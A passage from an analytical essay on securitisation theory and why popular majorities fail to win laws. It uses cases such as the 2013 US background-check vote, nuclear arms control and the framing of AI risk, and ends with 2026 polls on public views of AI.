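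Floyd does not think the majority has to consent. She considers the argument that democratic debate makes grave mistakes less likely, and replies that majorities still make them. Her example is the response to the Paris attacks of November 2015, when every EU member state supported France's request for help under the EU's mutual defence clause. She accepts that France had a just cause, but thinks the military campaign against Islamic State was likely to leave people less secure. If she is right, the example shows that unanimous consent is not enough to make a campaign just. It does not show that consent is unnecessary, because a check that sometimes fails can still prevent many mistakes.

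It is also unclear who should decide whether a threat is real. Floyd believes that objective threats to survival exist and that people can identify them. That is easy to accept for an epidemic that is already filling hospitals, but much harder for a possible future danger that experts disagree about. Officials who feared AI could be sincere but wrong, as Tony Blair was about Iraq, and so could officials who dismissed the danger.

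Roe's point about fast-tracking suggests that a government facing an urgent threat can act quickly and still consult the legislature. Britain tried to do both in early 2005, after the Law Lords' ruling. Ministers proposed control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts without imprisoning them, and gave Parliament very little time to debate the bill. The bill still met strong opposition in both houses, and ministers had to accept that judges would review individual orders. Parliament had also acted quickly in 2001, when it approved the detention power that the Law Lords later condemned.

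## Why can a worried majority fail to get a law?

A measure can fail even when the danger is real, the measure would do more good than harm, and most people want it. Its backers have to persuade officials, specialists and legislators as well as the public, and these groups look for different things. Legislators may also have little to lose by disappointing a majority, and in some legislatures a minority can block a bill.

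### One proposal, several audiences

In 2003 the Pentagon planned a market in which experts would bet on events in the Middle East. People with money at stake tend to reveal what they know, so the price of a bet would suggest how likely the event was. Behavioural economists and officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, liked the idea. Then two senators publicised the plan, whose designers had used the assassination of Yasser Arafat as an example. Newspapers called it grotesque, and the Pentagon cancelled it within a day.

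Salter tells this story in a chapter of the 2011 collection *Securitization Theory*. He argues that securitising moves take place in four settings (popular, elite, technocratic and scientific), each with its own rules about who may speak and what counts as a good argument. The economists won over the technocrats at DARPA by reasoning about prices and forecasts, but the same reasoning looked callous in a newspaper.

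Politicians and officials stopped the market within a day, before anyone could have found out what the public thought of it. They were reacting to press coverage and perhaps to what they expected voters to think. A proposal can therefore fail in the popular setting before most people have heard of it.

Salter judges whether a move has succeeded by asking how far people discuss the issue as part of a wider political debate, whether the audience accepts that the threat is existential, whether it accepts the proposed solution, and whether the securitising actor gets new or emergency powers. Opponents of Total Information Awareness, the data-searching programme that the Senate stopped in 2003, would have accepted that the threat was existential but not the proposed solution. They agreed that terrorism was a grave threat, but the librarians, privacy campaigners and libertarians among them did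 not want the state searching people's records.

In their INSS article, Wertman and Kaunert list the programme's review committee among its supporters. But in Salter's own account, scientists and civil libertarians on the committee had reservations, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the programme anyway. So there were doubts inside the Pentagon before the public debate began.

Salter gives two reasons for the programme's failure. In one passage the objectors think library records are none of the state's business, and in another they reject the particular powers that officials wanted. Officials could answer the second objection by asking for fewer powers, but that would not satisfy someone who wanted the state to stay out of library records altogether.

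In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that Salter does not connect his settings, which makes it hard to follow a policy from one to the next. Wertman and Kaunert add that he cannot explain why an actor needs one audience's consent but not another's. The Senate could stop Total Information Awareness because it had a say over the funding. Knowing which arguments senators find persuasive does not explain this power, which is a matter of formal support.

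### Three streams that have to meet

In another chapter of the same book, Léonard and Kaunert try to connect the audiences by borrowing from John Kingdon, an American political scientist. In a 1984 book, Kingdon asked why governments take up an idea at one time and ignore it at another. He described three largely independent streams of activity.

In the problem stream, a condition such as poverty or illness becomes a political problem only when decision-makers think government should act on it. They can come to think so because of statistics or a focusing event, meaning a disaster or attack that suddenly draws attention to a danger. Léonard and Kaunert take the main audience in this stream to be other decision-makers.

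In the policy stream, specialists in government, universities and think tanks develop proposals, often before anyone has asked for them. A proposal tends to survive if it is technically feasible, fits the specialists' values and can work within likely constraints such as a tight budget. In the politics stream, the public mood, elections and pressure groups affect what can pass. Unconvinced decision-makers may want concessions in return for their support. The audience in this stream includes these decision-makers and the general public.

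A new policy becomes possible when the streams meet. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and it usually closes quickly. A change in the problem stream or the politics stream can open one, but a new proposal cannot. Advocates therefore need a proposal ready before a disaster creates demand for it, because they may miss the window if they start drafting afterwards.

Léonard and Kaunert apply the model to a 2003 British plan to process asylum claims in centres outside the European Union. Britain had received a record 85,865 applications in 2002, and politicians in both main parties described asylum seekers as a security problem. Early drafts of the plan discussed terrorism and military action in the countries that people were fleeing. The version that Tony Blair sent to other EU governments in March 2003 left both out and emphasised costs and efficiency. Germany and Sweden opposed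 the plan in public, left-liberal newspapers wrote about "camps", and Britain withdrew it in June.

Léonard and Kaunert conclude that the plan succeeded in the problem and policy streams but failed in the politics stream. However, it was mainly British politicians who accepted the problem and mainly foreign governments that refused the plan, and those governments may never have seen asylum seekers as a threat. The case therefore cannot show the same audience accepting a danger and rejecting the remedy. Léonard and Kaunert also treat the other EU governments as an audience in both the policy and politics streams, so a researcher could place their refusal in either.

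The streams still help show what a campaign lacks. For example, if officials see a problem but specialists have no workable proposal, more warnings will not produce a law.

### Opinion that costs no votes

Salience matters because legislators have more reason to follow an opinion if it could change how people vote. A voter may tell a pollster that she supports a bill and never think about it again, while her neighbour opposes the bill and votes on that issue alone.

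Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 80,000 support a bill and 20,000 oppose it. If the legislator votes against the bill, 1% of its supporters would vote against the legislator over it. If the legislator votes for the bill, 10% of its opponents would do the same. The legislator therefore loses 800 votes by opposing the bill and 2,000 by supporting it. If a campaign raises support to 90,000 and the percentages stay the same, the losses become 900 and 1,000, so opposing the bill is still safer. If the campaign instead raises the share of supporters who would vote on the issue from 1% to 3%, without adding any supporters, the legislator loses 2,400 votes by opposing the bill and still loses 2,000 by supporting it, so supporting it becomes safer.

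Supporters may also find it harder to organise. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out that people who would each gain a little from a policy have little reason to join a campaign for it, because they will benefit whether they join or not. A company that expects a large loss has a much stronger reason to pay for a lobbyist.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page describe E. E. Schattschneider's related suggestion that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict involves few people and attracts little attention. Pepper Culpepper developed this idea in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Most voters find takeover law boring, and Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians deferred to managers' expertise, and managers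 could lobby without much public opposition. Managers had less control over the rules on executive pay because the issue angered voters, which gave politicians something to gain by defying managers.

The comparison is imperfect because takeover law is more technical than executive pay, as well as less salient. Managers may have got their way on takeovers partly because legislators needed their help to understand the subject. If so, public attention would reduce their influence without removing it.

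Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that elites and institutions mainly determine policy when the public does not rank an issue highly, so campaigners should make AI more salient. For the general claim about who determines policy, they cite an earlier study and do not test the claim themselves. They also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in believing that mobilisation works.

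### How often does the majority get its way?

Older studies found that American federal policy matched majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. Gilens and Page (2014) suspected that this figure exaggerates the public's influence. If most people and the rich want the same law, and Congress passes it to please the rich, the majority gets the law it wants without having influenced the decision.

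To separate the two, they used 1,779 questions from national polls between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. They checked whether the government made each change within four years. For every question they estimated support among people on median incomes, who represented average citizens, and among people at the 90th income percentile, who represented economic elites.

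They also calculated how far powerful interest groups leaned towards or against each change. Groups that felt strongly counted as one and groups that felt less strongly as a half. The score was:

ln(supporting groups + 1) − ln(opposing groups + 1)

Because the score uses logarithms, each additional supporting group raises it by less than the one before. If nobody opposes a change, going from one supporting group to two raises the score by about 0.41, while going from ten to eleven raises it by only 0.09.

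Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, elites and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When they put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for elites and interest groups barely changed. The table gives the model's estimated probability of a policy change, with the other two sets of preferences held neutral.

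| Whose support varies | Chance of change with low support | Chance of change with high support |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Economic elites | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Average citizens can still get the policies they favour, because they often want the same things as the elites (the two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.78). The "elites" had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which made them well off but not a ruling class. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Pollsters tend to ask about fairly prominent issues, so the data are of little use for studying the obscure ones that interested Culpepper.

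Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the test could greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. When two groups agree this often, there are few disagreements a model can use to separate their influence. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, he also found that when average Americans and elites disagreed, average Americans got their preferred outcome about as often as elites did.

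Gilens and Page answered Bashir's simulation in a separate note, and in a later article they repeated that less well-off Americans have essentially no influence. Bashir's count of wins does not settle whether average citizens influence policy. If elites want a change, average citizens oppose it and Congress does nothing, that counts as a win for the citizens, but Congress may just have been unable to agree.

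Researchers had often studied only policies on which income groups disagreed, because these seemed the best test of whom the government obeys. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this choice introduced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. An invented example with equal numbers of policies in each row shows how this can happen.

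| Type of policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich like it more | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The rich like it more | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| The poor like it more | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor like it more | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Within each type, the government adopts more policies as support among the poor rises. But if we combine the types, it adopts 40% of policies whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them, so their support seems not to matter. The table does not prove that it does matter, because the share adopted is also always ten points below support among the rich. A researcher would need other evidence to tell whether support among the poor has any effect.

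The objection about selecting disagreements does not apply directly to Gilens and Page's main model, which used all 1,779 cases, though Enns thinks other common methods can mislead just as badly. The objection may apply to Bashir's count, which relies on disagreements. Given these criticisms, it is unsafe to claim that average Americans have no influence on policy.

Large majorities often fail to get the changes they want, whichever side of the dispute is right about whom policy follows. Gilens and Page reported that even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only 43% of the time.

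Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found something similar in American states. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), they estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies, including ones on abortion, gambling, health care and immigration. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, no better than chance. Yet states where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it.

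Both findings can be true. For example, support for a law might be 45%, 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% in five states, each of which passes it only when support exceeds 70%. Legislators are responding to opinion, because only the two states with the most support have the law. But two of the other states lack the law even though a majority there wants it.

Lax and Phillips found that policy matched opinion more often on salient issues. Interest groups had more effect on whether the mismatches were liberal or conservative than on how many there were. These results support the argument about salience more than the idea that lobbyists are the main reason majorities lose. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues in Congress and, according to Gilens and Page's summary, also found that the side with more resources was only modestly more likely to win.

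### Places where a bill can die

A worried majority can fail to get a law partly because a bill has to survive several votes, while its opponents need to win only one. Political scientists call each stage at which someone can stop a bill a veto point. If a bill has an 80% chance of surviving each of five independent stages, it has only a 33% chance of becoming law.

The United States has other veto points besides the votes in both houses and the president's signature. A committee can refuse to consider a bill, and the leaders of the House of Representatives can decline to hold a vote on it. In 2013, as for decades before, Senate rules also required the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators could block a bill that the other 59 supported. Senators call this kind of obstruction a filibuster.

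Veto points can also block a hasty emergency power or make existing safety laws harder to repeal. They favour whatever law is already in force, and there may be very little for a new technology.

### Background checks for gun buyers

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. At the time, federal law required licensed dealers, but not private sellers, to check whether a buyer was barred from owning a gun, for example because of a criminal record. President Obama responded to the shooting by asking Congress to extend the checks to all sales.

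In an ABC News/Washington Post poll in April 2013, 86% of Americans favoured background checks on buyers at gun shows and online. In several other polls that year, around 90% supported checks on all gun sales.

Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, wrote a compromise that extended background checks to sales at gun shows and sales advertised online or in print. It exempted many private transfers between friends and relatives, and banned a national gun registry. On 17 April the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour, but the compromise failed because party leaders had agreed that amendments to the gun bill would need 60 votes.

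Four Republicans voted yes and five Democrats voted no. One of the five, majority leader Harry Reid, supported the amendment but switched his vote to no so that Senate rules would let him bring it back later. Counting him, the amendment had 55 supporters.

In Kingdon's terms, the massacre was a focusing event, and the proposal was ready because campaigners had wanted wider checks for years. The public mood seemed favourable too, but the backers lacked enough votes in the politics stream. If the Senate had required a simple majority instead of 60 votes, the amendment would have passed, unless some senators had then voted differently. It might still not have become law, because Republicans controlled the House and their leaders had not promised a vote on it.

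The 60-vote rule does not explain why 45 senators were willing to oppose such a popular amendment. One possible explanation is salience: in a Gallup poll that April, only 4% of Americans named guns as the country's most important problem. Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of people who prioritised gun rights had given money to a group involved in the issue, compared with about one in twenty of those who prioritised gun control. The National Rifle Association opposed the amendment and warned senators that it would count the vote in its ratings of them.

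Legislators had reason to fear gun owners who cared strongly about the issue. Colorado passed universal background checks and a limit on ammunition magazines in March 2013, and that September voters recalled two state senators who had supported the laws. The recalls came too late to influence the vote in Washington, but they suggest that a legislator could support popular gun laws and still lose office.

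Fear of losing the next election does not explain every no vote. Heidi Heitkamp, a North Dakota Democrat, voted no although she would not face voters again until 2018. She may still have been thinking about her state's gun owners, or may have thought the amendment was wrong. Opponents pointed out that it would not have stopped the Sandy Hook killer, who used guns his mother had bought legally. Party loyalty also mattered. Only four of the 45 Republicans supported the amendment, and Toomey later said some of his colleagues did not want to be seen helping Obama.

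The public may also have been less committed than the early polls suggested. When Gallup asked later in April whether the Senate should have passed the measure to expand background checks, 65% said yes and 29% said no. When Pew asked how people felt about the result, 47% were disappointed or angry and 39% were relieved or very happy. Some people who liked background checks in principle evidently disliked this bill, distrusted its supporters or did not mind much when it failed.

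Support for broader background checks was much lower in later referendums than in polls. About 59% of voters in Washington State approved them in 2014. In 2016 a similar measure passed in Nevada with just over 50% and lost in Maine with about 48%. Referendum voters differ from poll respondents, and they had heard months of advertising from both sides, but the gap is too large to ignore. A senator who doubted that 86% of his voters would still want the law after a hard campaign may have been right.

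The case therefore supports the argument about veto points most clearly, at least for the Senate vote. It is also consistent with the argument about salience, but it cannot distinguish the influence of committed gun owners' votes from that of the NRA's lobbying, because much of the NRA's power comes from its ability to mobilise those voters. It also cannot distinguish either influence from party loyalty or honest doubts about the bill.

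Nine years later the Senate passed a narrower gun law under the same 60-vote rule. In May 2022 a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later 65 senators, including 15 Republicans, voted to tighten background checks on buyers under 21 and to require more sellers to become licensed dealers, who must run checks. The law did not require checks on all private sales.

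## What kind of threat has AI been presented as?

People who agree that AI is a threat may have different dangers in mind, whereas the senators who voted on background checks all knew what the danger was and disagreed about the remedy. Some people fear that humans will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and they may want every country to slow down. Others fear that China will build such systems before the United States does, so they may want their own country to speed up. A speaker could convince both groups that AI is dangerous and still find no measure they would both support.

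### Who gives the warning, and what they ask for

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) identifies humanity as the referent object and the world's leaders as the intended audience. One of those leaders, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September.

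The statement proposed no policy, so legislators who agreed with it had nothing to vote on. This probably made it easier to sign, because people could support it even if they disagreed about what to do. CAIS later helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner described a different threat in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". The referent object was the United States, as the leader of what he called the free world, and the main threat was China. He wanted the American government to run a project to build superintelligence first, and wrote largely for people who could influence national security policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025),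 in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that he had worked at OpenAI and founded an AI investment firm, so his professional interests may have affected his views.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The recommendation is much more definite than the CAIS statement, and Congress could vote on it, at least by funding the program. But such a program could add to the danger that CAIS described. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an AI arms race.

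AI developers issued their own warnings in 2026, in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. His audience therefore had to include rival companies as well as governments.

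Amodei's request for evaluators is the closest of his three to something a legislature could vote on. A bill would have to specify who appoints the evaluators, what they may see and what happens when they object to a project. A bill on the pace of progress would have to specify which projects must wait and for how long.

Developers can also act on their own warnings. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors. If it does so because of the danger it described, the securitisation will be successful by Floyd's test, even if no government has made a rule.

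Developers know their systems better than most outsiders do, which gives their warnings authority, but they also have products to sell. Bareis and colleagues argue that powerful companies promote the idea of artificial general intelligence to raise their own value, and that a developer who warns of losing control is certain to get attention. Even a sincere warning can advertise how powerful a product is, so an audience cannot judge the danger from the speaker's motives alone.

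### When humanity competes with the nation

The CAIS statement was an attempt at macrosecuritisation, or securitisation above the level of the state, with humanity as the referent object. In a dissertation completed shortly before his death in March 2023, the Canadian international relations scholar Nathan Sears asked why such attempts keep failing. The tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract.

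No world government can authorise measures on humanity's behalf, so the great powers have to. Sears therefore treats them as the audience whose formal support matters. They hear two competing accounts of the danger. One is that the technology threatens everyone and states should restrain themselves together. The other is that a rival state is the threat and the technology is a means of defence against it. Sears argues that macrosecuritisation fails when leaders fear the rival more than they fear the technology.

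He names three factors that influence which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much sway domestic groups have over the state, and what political leaders believe about threats. He examines the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. The American government formed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal in January 1946. Its report in March proposed a global authority to manage all weapons-related parts of nuclear production, leaving only peaceful uses to individual states, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

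Bernard Baruch took a plan based on this report to the United Nations on 14 June. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes his opening line, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." His speech fits the 1998 theory closely. He said that humanity was in danger and the matter was urgent, and he proposed an exceptional remedy that required states to give up some of their sovereignty.

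The two governments could not agree on who should disarm first. The Soviet Union would not renounce the bomb while the United States still had it, and the United States would not destroy its bombs until the controls were working. Meanwhile, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

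Baruch's plan failed because the Soviet government withheld its formal support, not because everyone found the plan too radical. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the period from 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, and their summary of the paper includes the lesson that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. But President Truman was only half persuaded of the danger, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. Truman's government still formally supported the plan by proposing it, but the plan could not work without Soviet support as well.

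It is hard to tell how much of this failure was due to the way leaders described the threat. Even if Truman and Stalin had both feared for humanity, each would have worried that the other would cheat if he disarmed first. Sears allows for this by including the balance of power among the influences he considers, but one case cannot show which influence mattered most. Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, based on the same atomic talks and on climate negotiations from 1987 to 1992. They argue that in a world of sovereign states, policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as a permanent part of life instead of an emergency they could end.

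Securitising humanity could also be dangerous if it succeeded. In the subtitle of *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalise power. A government that believed a single laboratory could destroy the world might try to watch every laboratory, and perhaps every person. Wæver's worry about emergency powers would then apply to the whole world, and no other state would be left to object.

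### How a danger becomes permanent

Scientists and governments know far more about nuclear war than they did in 1946, but nuclear weapons still exist. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why.

Timing is part of the explanation. When the nuclear bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. By the time most of them accepted that it did, governments had built armies, alliances and military plans around it. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people can change a technology most easily when they know least about the harm it will do.

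Many people also believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, although a war would be far worse if it came. If, for illustration, deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, a president who served for eight years would face a risk of about 8%, which may seem worth taking. Over a century, the risk would be about 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit of relying on deterrence and leaves most of the danger to later generations.

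Public opinion does little to change this pattern. Surveys during the Cold War and more recently suggest that many Americans and Russians think they have a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet most do not name it as one of their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues suggested that this was because people felt they could do nothing about nuclear war and saw it as a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were immediate problems.

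The lock-in paper suggests that the same thing could happen with AI, but does not predict that it will. Making superintelligence safe may take a long series of partial repairs, some of which may not last, although the danger may seem to be one that would end once developers learned to make such systems safe. The danger in any one year could then look small while each new model earned its developer more money.

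Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments own, AI is a product that private companies sell to businesses and the public. AI might become locked in less because of military deterrence than because customers depend on it. If so, a law would be harder to pass after a decade of widespread use than before it, even if more people believed in the danger by then.

### Should AI be a matter of national security?

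In 2024 the researcher Gideon Futerman used Sears's work to criticise Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 uses of "national security", six of "humanity" and seven of "existential". He found that only one of the seven clearly referred to the danger AI poses to everyone, while three described a race with China. Word counts are a crude guide to an argument, but Aschenbrenner's stated principles also put America's lead ahead of caution.

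Futerman argued that the essay could help create the race it described. If American officials believe the nation's survival depends on reaching superintelligence first, they will not want to pause or share control. Chinese officials may then conclude the same about China.

Aschenbrenner argues for speed partly on safety grounds. He thinks a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to slow down and make its systems safe, while a lead of a month or two would not. Futerman doubts that officials would give up a lead they had come to see as essential to survival. The Manhattan Project continued after Nazi Germany's bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

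He also thought a race could lead to war. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, other nuclear powers would have a reason to attack before the United States finished building it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) contains a similar argument and adds that foreign spies might steal the model and erase the United States' lead.

One reader who replied to Futerman agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives, but still thought he was more likely to be right about the best course. Another asked why anyone should expect the great powers to unite against AI. Someone also objected that Futerman was trying to prove a fact by definition. Sears counts macrosecuritisation as a failure only when states do not deal adequately with the danger, so the failures are dangerous by definition. Evidence from the cases is still needed to show that national security thinking causes them. Futerman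 conceded that he had worded the point badly.

One reader asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a global agreement was likely. The reader thought national security officials might have more influence with Republicans than AI safety campaigners had. Futerman answered that pessimism about global agreement did not justify choosing an approach with a very poor record, especially one that could undermine ordinary regulation.

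Futerman's reply shows why someone might reject Aschenbrenner's plan, but it does not make global agreement much more likely. His examples of at least partial success include action on the ozone hole and biological weapons. The ozone agreement did not require any great power to give up a decisive military advantage, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence. Biological weapons are a better comparison but do not clearly support him. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons and negotiated the convention afterwards. The United States wanted to stop its adversaries from acquiring such weapons, and the result made everyone safer.

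The same could happen with AI. A government that feared a biological attack could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology. If it feared Chinese spies, it could make companies guard their models more carefully, which would also keep the models away from terrorists. Writing about nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones goes further and argues that protecting humanity will not succeed unless states see it as part of their own national interest.

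*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends treating AI as a national security matter, but it proposes more than competition. States would sabotage AI projects that threatened the balance of power, track AI chips to stop rogue actors from smuggling them, and make more chips at home. A legislature could vote on chip tracking and domestic manufacturing, but intelligence agencies and the military would presumably handle sabotage.

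A national security argument can therefore support or obstruct safety rules, depending on what officials fear. Officials who worry that AI will escape control or help terrorists have a reason to restrain their own companies, while those who worry only about a rival's lead have a reason to leave those companies alone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the resulting case against regulation as nearly irresistible.

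### What 25 American texts can tell us

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these different arguments in 25 American "speech acts" from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

They distinguished a threat logic from a risk logic. In the threat logic, speakers point to an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional measures. The risk logic is based partly on Corry's idea of riskification. Two government documents show the difference.

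| Share of all codings in the document | President Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | National Security Commission on AI, interim report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report also contained 696 references to China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the commission and the White House may have differed because of their jobs, since a security commission looks for enemies and a White House drafting rules for many departments looks for things to regulate. Politics may also explain the difference, since most of the texts with a threat logic date from Donald Trump's first term, while the risk logic was more common under Joe Biden. But an order Trump signed in 2020 leaned towards risk. They call the evidence inconclusive, and twenty-five texts are too few to separate the two explanations.

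Most of the technical and scientific texts presented humanity as the thing in danger. The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, warned of catastrophe but asked for international governance, which the authors classify as a risk logic. They put the CAIS statement in the threat category because it mentions extinction and compares AI with nuclear war. That choice is debatable, since the statement names no enemy, proposes no exceptional measure, and calls the danger a "risk".

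The authors conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk and gradually bring it into ordinary policymaking. Biden's order required some developers to report on their training and test results, and the authors count this requirement as normal politics. They think AI would probably have to be securitised before a government could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability.

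A campaign that wants reporting rules may therefore not need to persuade anyone that humanity could die out. The authors also suggest that policies based on risk last longer and lead to more cooperation, but the word counts do not show this. Biden's order emphasised risk, and President Trump still revoked it in January 2025.

A collection of texts also cannot show how audiences reacted to them. A senator who read the commission's report might have become worried about China, about AI, or about neither. A long report that few people read can add far more to the counts than a single sentence repeated by the president of the European Commission. Researchers would need votes, surveys or experiments to find out whether anyone accepted that there was a threat or supported a response.

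### Are the extinction claims too weak to act on?

Some people reject the threat itself because they find the case for it unconvincing. Bareis and colleagues examined how well academic work makes that case. On 27 September 2024, they searched two large databases for articles on AI and existential risk. They had 81 peer-reviewed articles after removing duplicates and less relevant papers.

Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in the articles they reviewed. Some authors assumed that AI would become conscious as it improved, without explaining how. Others gave precise probabilities for events nobody has observed. One estimated a 5% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive within a few years, and another suggested that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make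 speculation look like measurement. Almost none of the articles discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that any future AI would depend on.

Their political objection is that legislators have limited attention, so those who focus on extinction may neglect existing problems, such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

Bareis and colleagues sometimes conflate different threats themselves. They cite Vice President JD Vance's ties to technology investors as a sign that existential risk has become central to American policymaking. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Vance warning in Paris in 2025 about "hostile foreign adversaries" who would turn AI into a weapon. Someone with that fear could want American companies to develop AI faster.

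Defenders of the extinction warnings can reply that their main argument does not depend on the weakest assumptions in these articles. An AI system could be dangerous without being conscious if it could plan, persuade and hack better than people do while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes these abilities similarly in a paper that Bareis and colleagues quote. A shortage of chips could delay such a system without preventing it, and a badly supported estimate of the danger does not show that the danger is small.

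The review is also a limited test of the whole debate. It excludes blogs, books and commentaries, which it acknowledges dominate discussion of the subject. Its search is also two years old, so it cannot account for what newer systems have done. This affects sceptical arguments too, including one the review cites with approval, the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that physical limits and declining research productivity make runaway growth unlikely.

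Without a good estimate of the danger, defenders still can't easily say how much a society should give up to reduce it. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and its probability could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. A complete halt to AI development would remove all of the risk but do 20 units of harm itself. It would prevent 100 units of expected harm if the probability is 10% but only one unit if it is 0.1%, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability is above 2%. A duty to report test results would remove a tenth of the risk and do 0.05 units of harm. It would prevent between 0.1 and 10 units of expected harm, so a legislator could reasonably vote for it at any probability in the range.

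## What does the public believe about AI risk, and which measures does it back?

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI could endanger humanity, and most wanted stricter regulation. Very few called AI one of the issues that mattered most to them. These results separately measure whether people accept that AI is a threat, whether they support a response, and how much they care about AI compared with other issues. News reports tend to merge them into one story about public concern.

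Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,506 adults online in early October, including 3,526 registered voters, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Quinnipiac University published a poll at about the same time. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported it in Arabic, so the original English wording may differ slightly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers another October poll, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation in Chicago. On salience, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument.

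| Poll | Acceptance of the threat | Support for a response | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 62% of voters say AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans support stricter regulation | – |
| Quinnipiac, about 1 October 2026 | 73% are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards; 47% would slow development and 30% would pause it | – |
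| AP-NORC, October 2026 | – | 64% say development is "too fast"; about 80% say it is very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control | – |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% say AI is likely to cause human extinction | – | 6% put AI among their top two issues |

### How many people accept the threat?

The share of people who accept the threat ranges from 27% to 73%, probably in large part because the survey questions measure different degrees of belief. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of destroying humanity could be concerned about this and agree that it could happen, but deny that it is likely.

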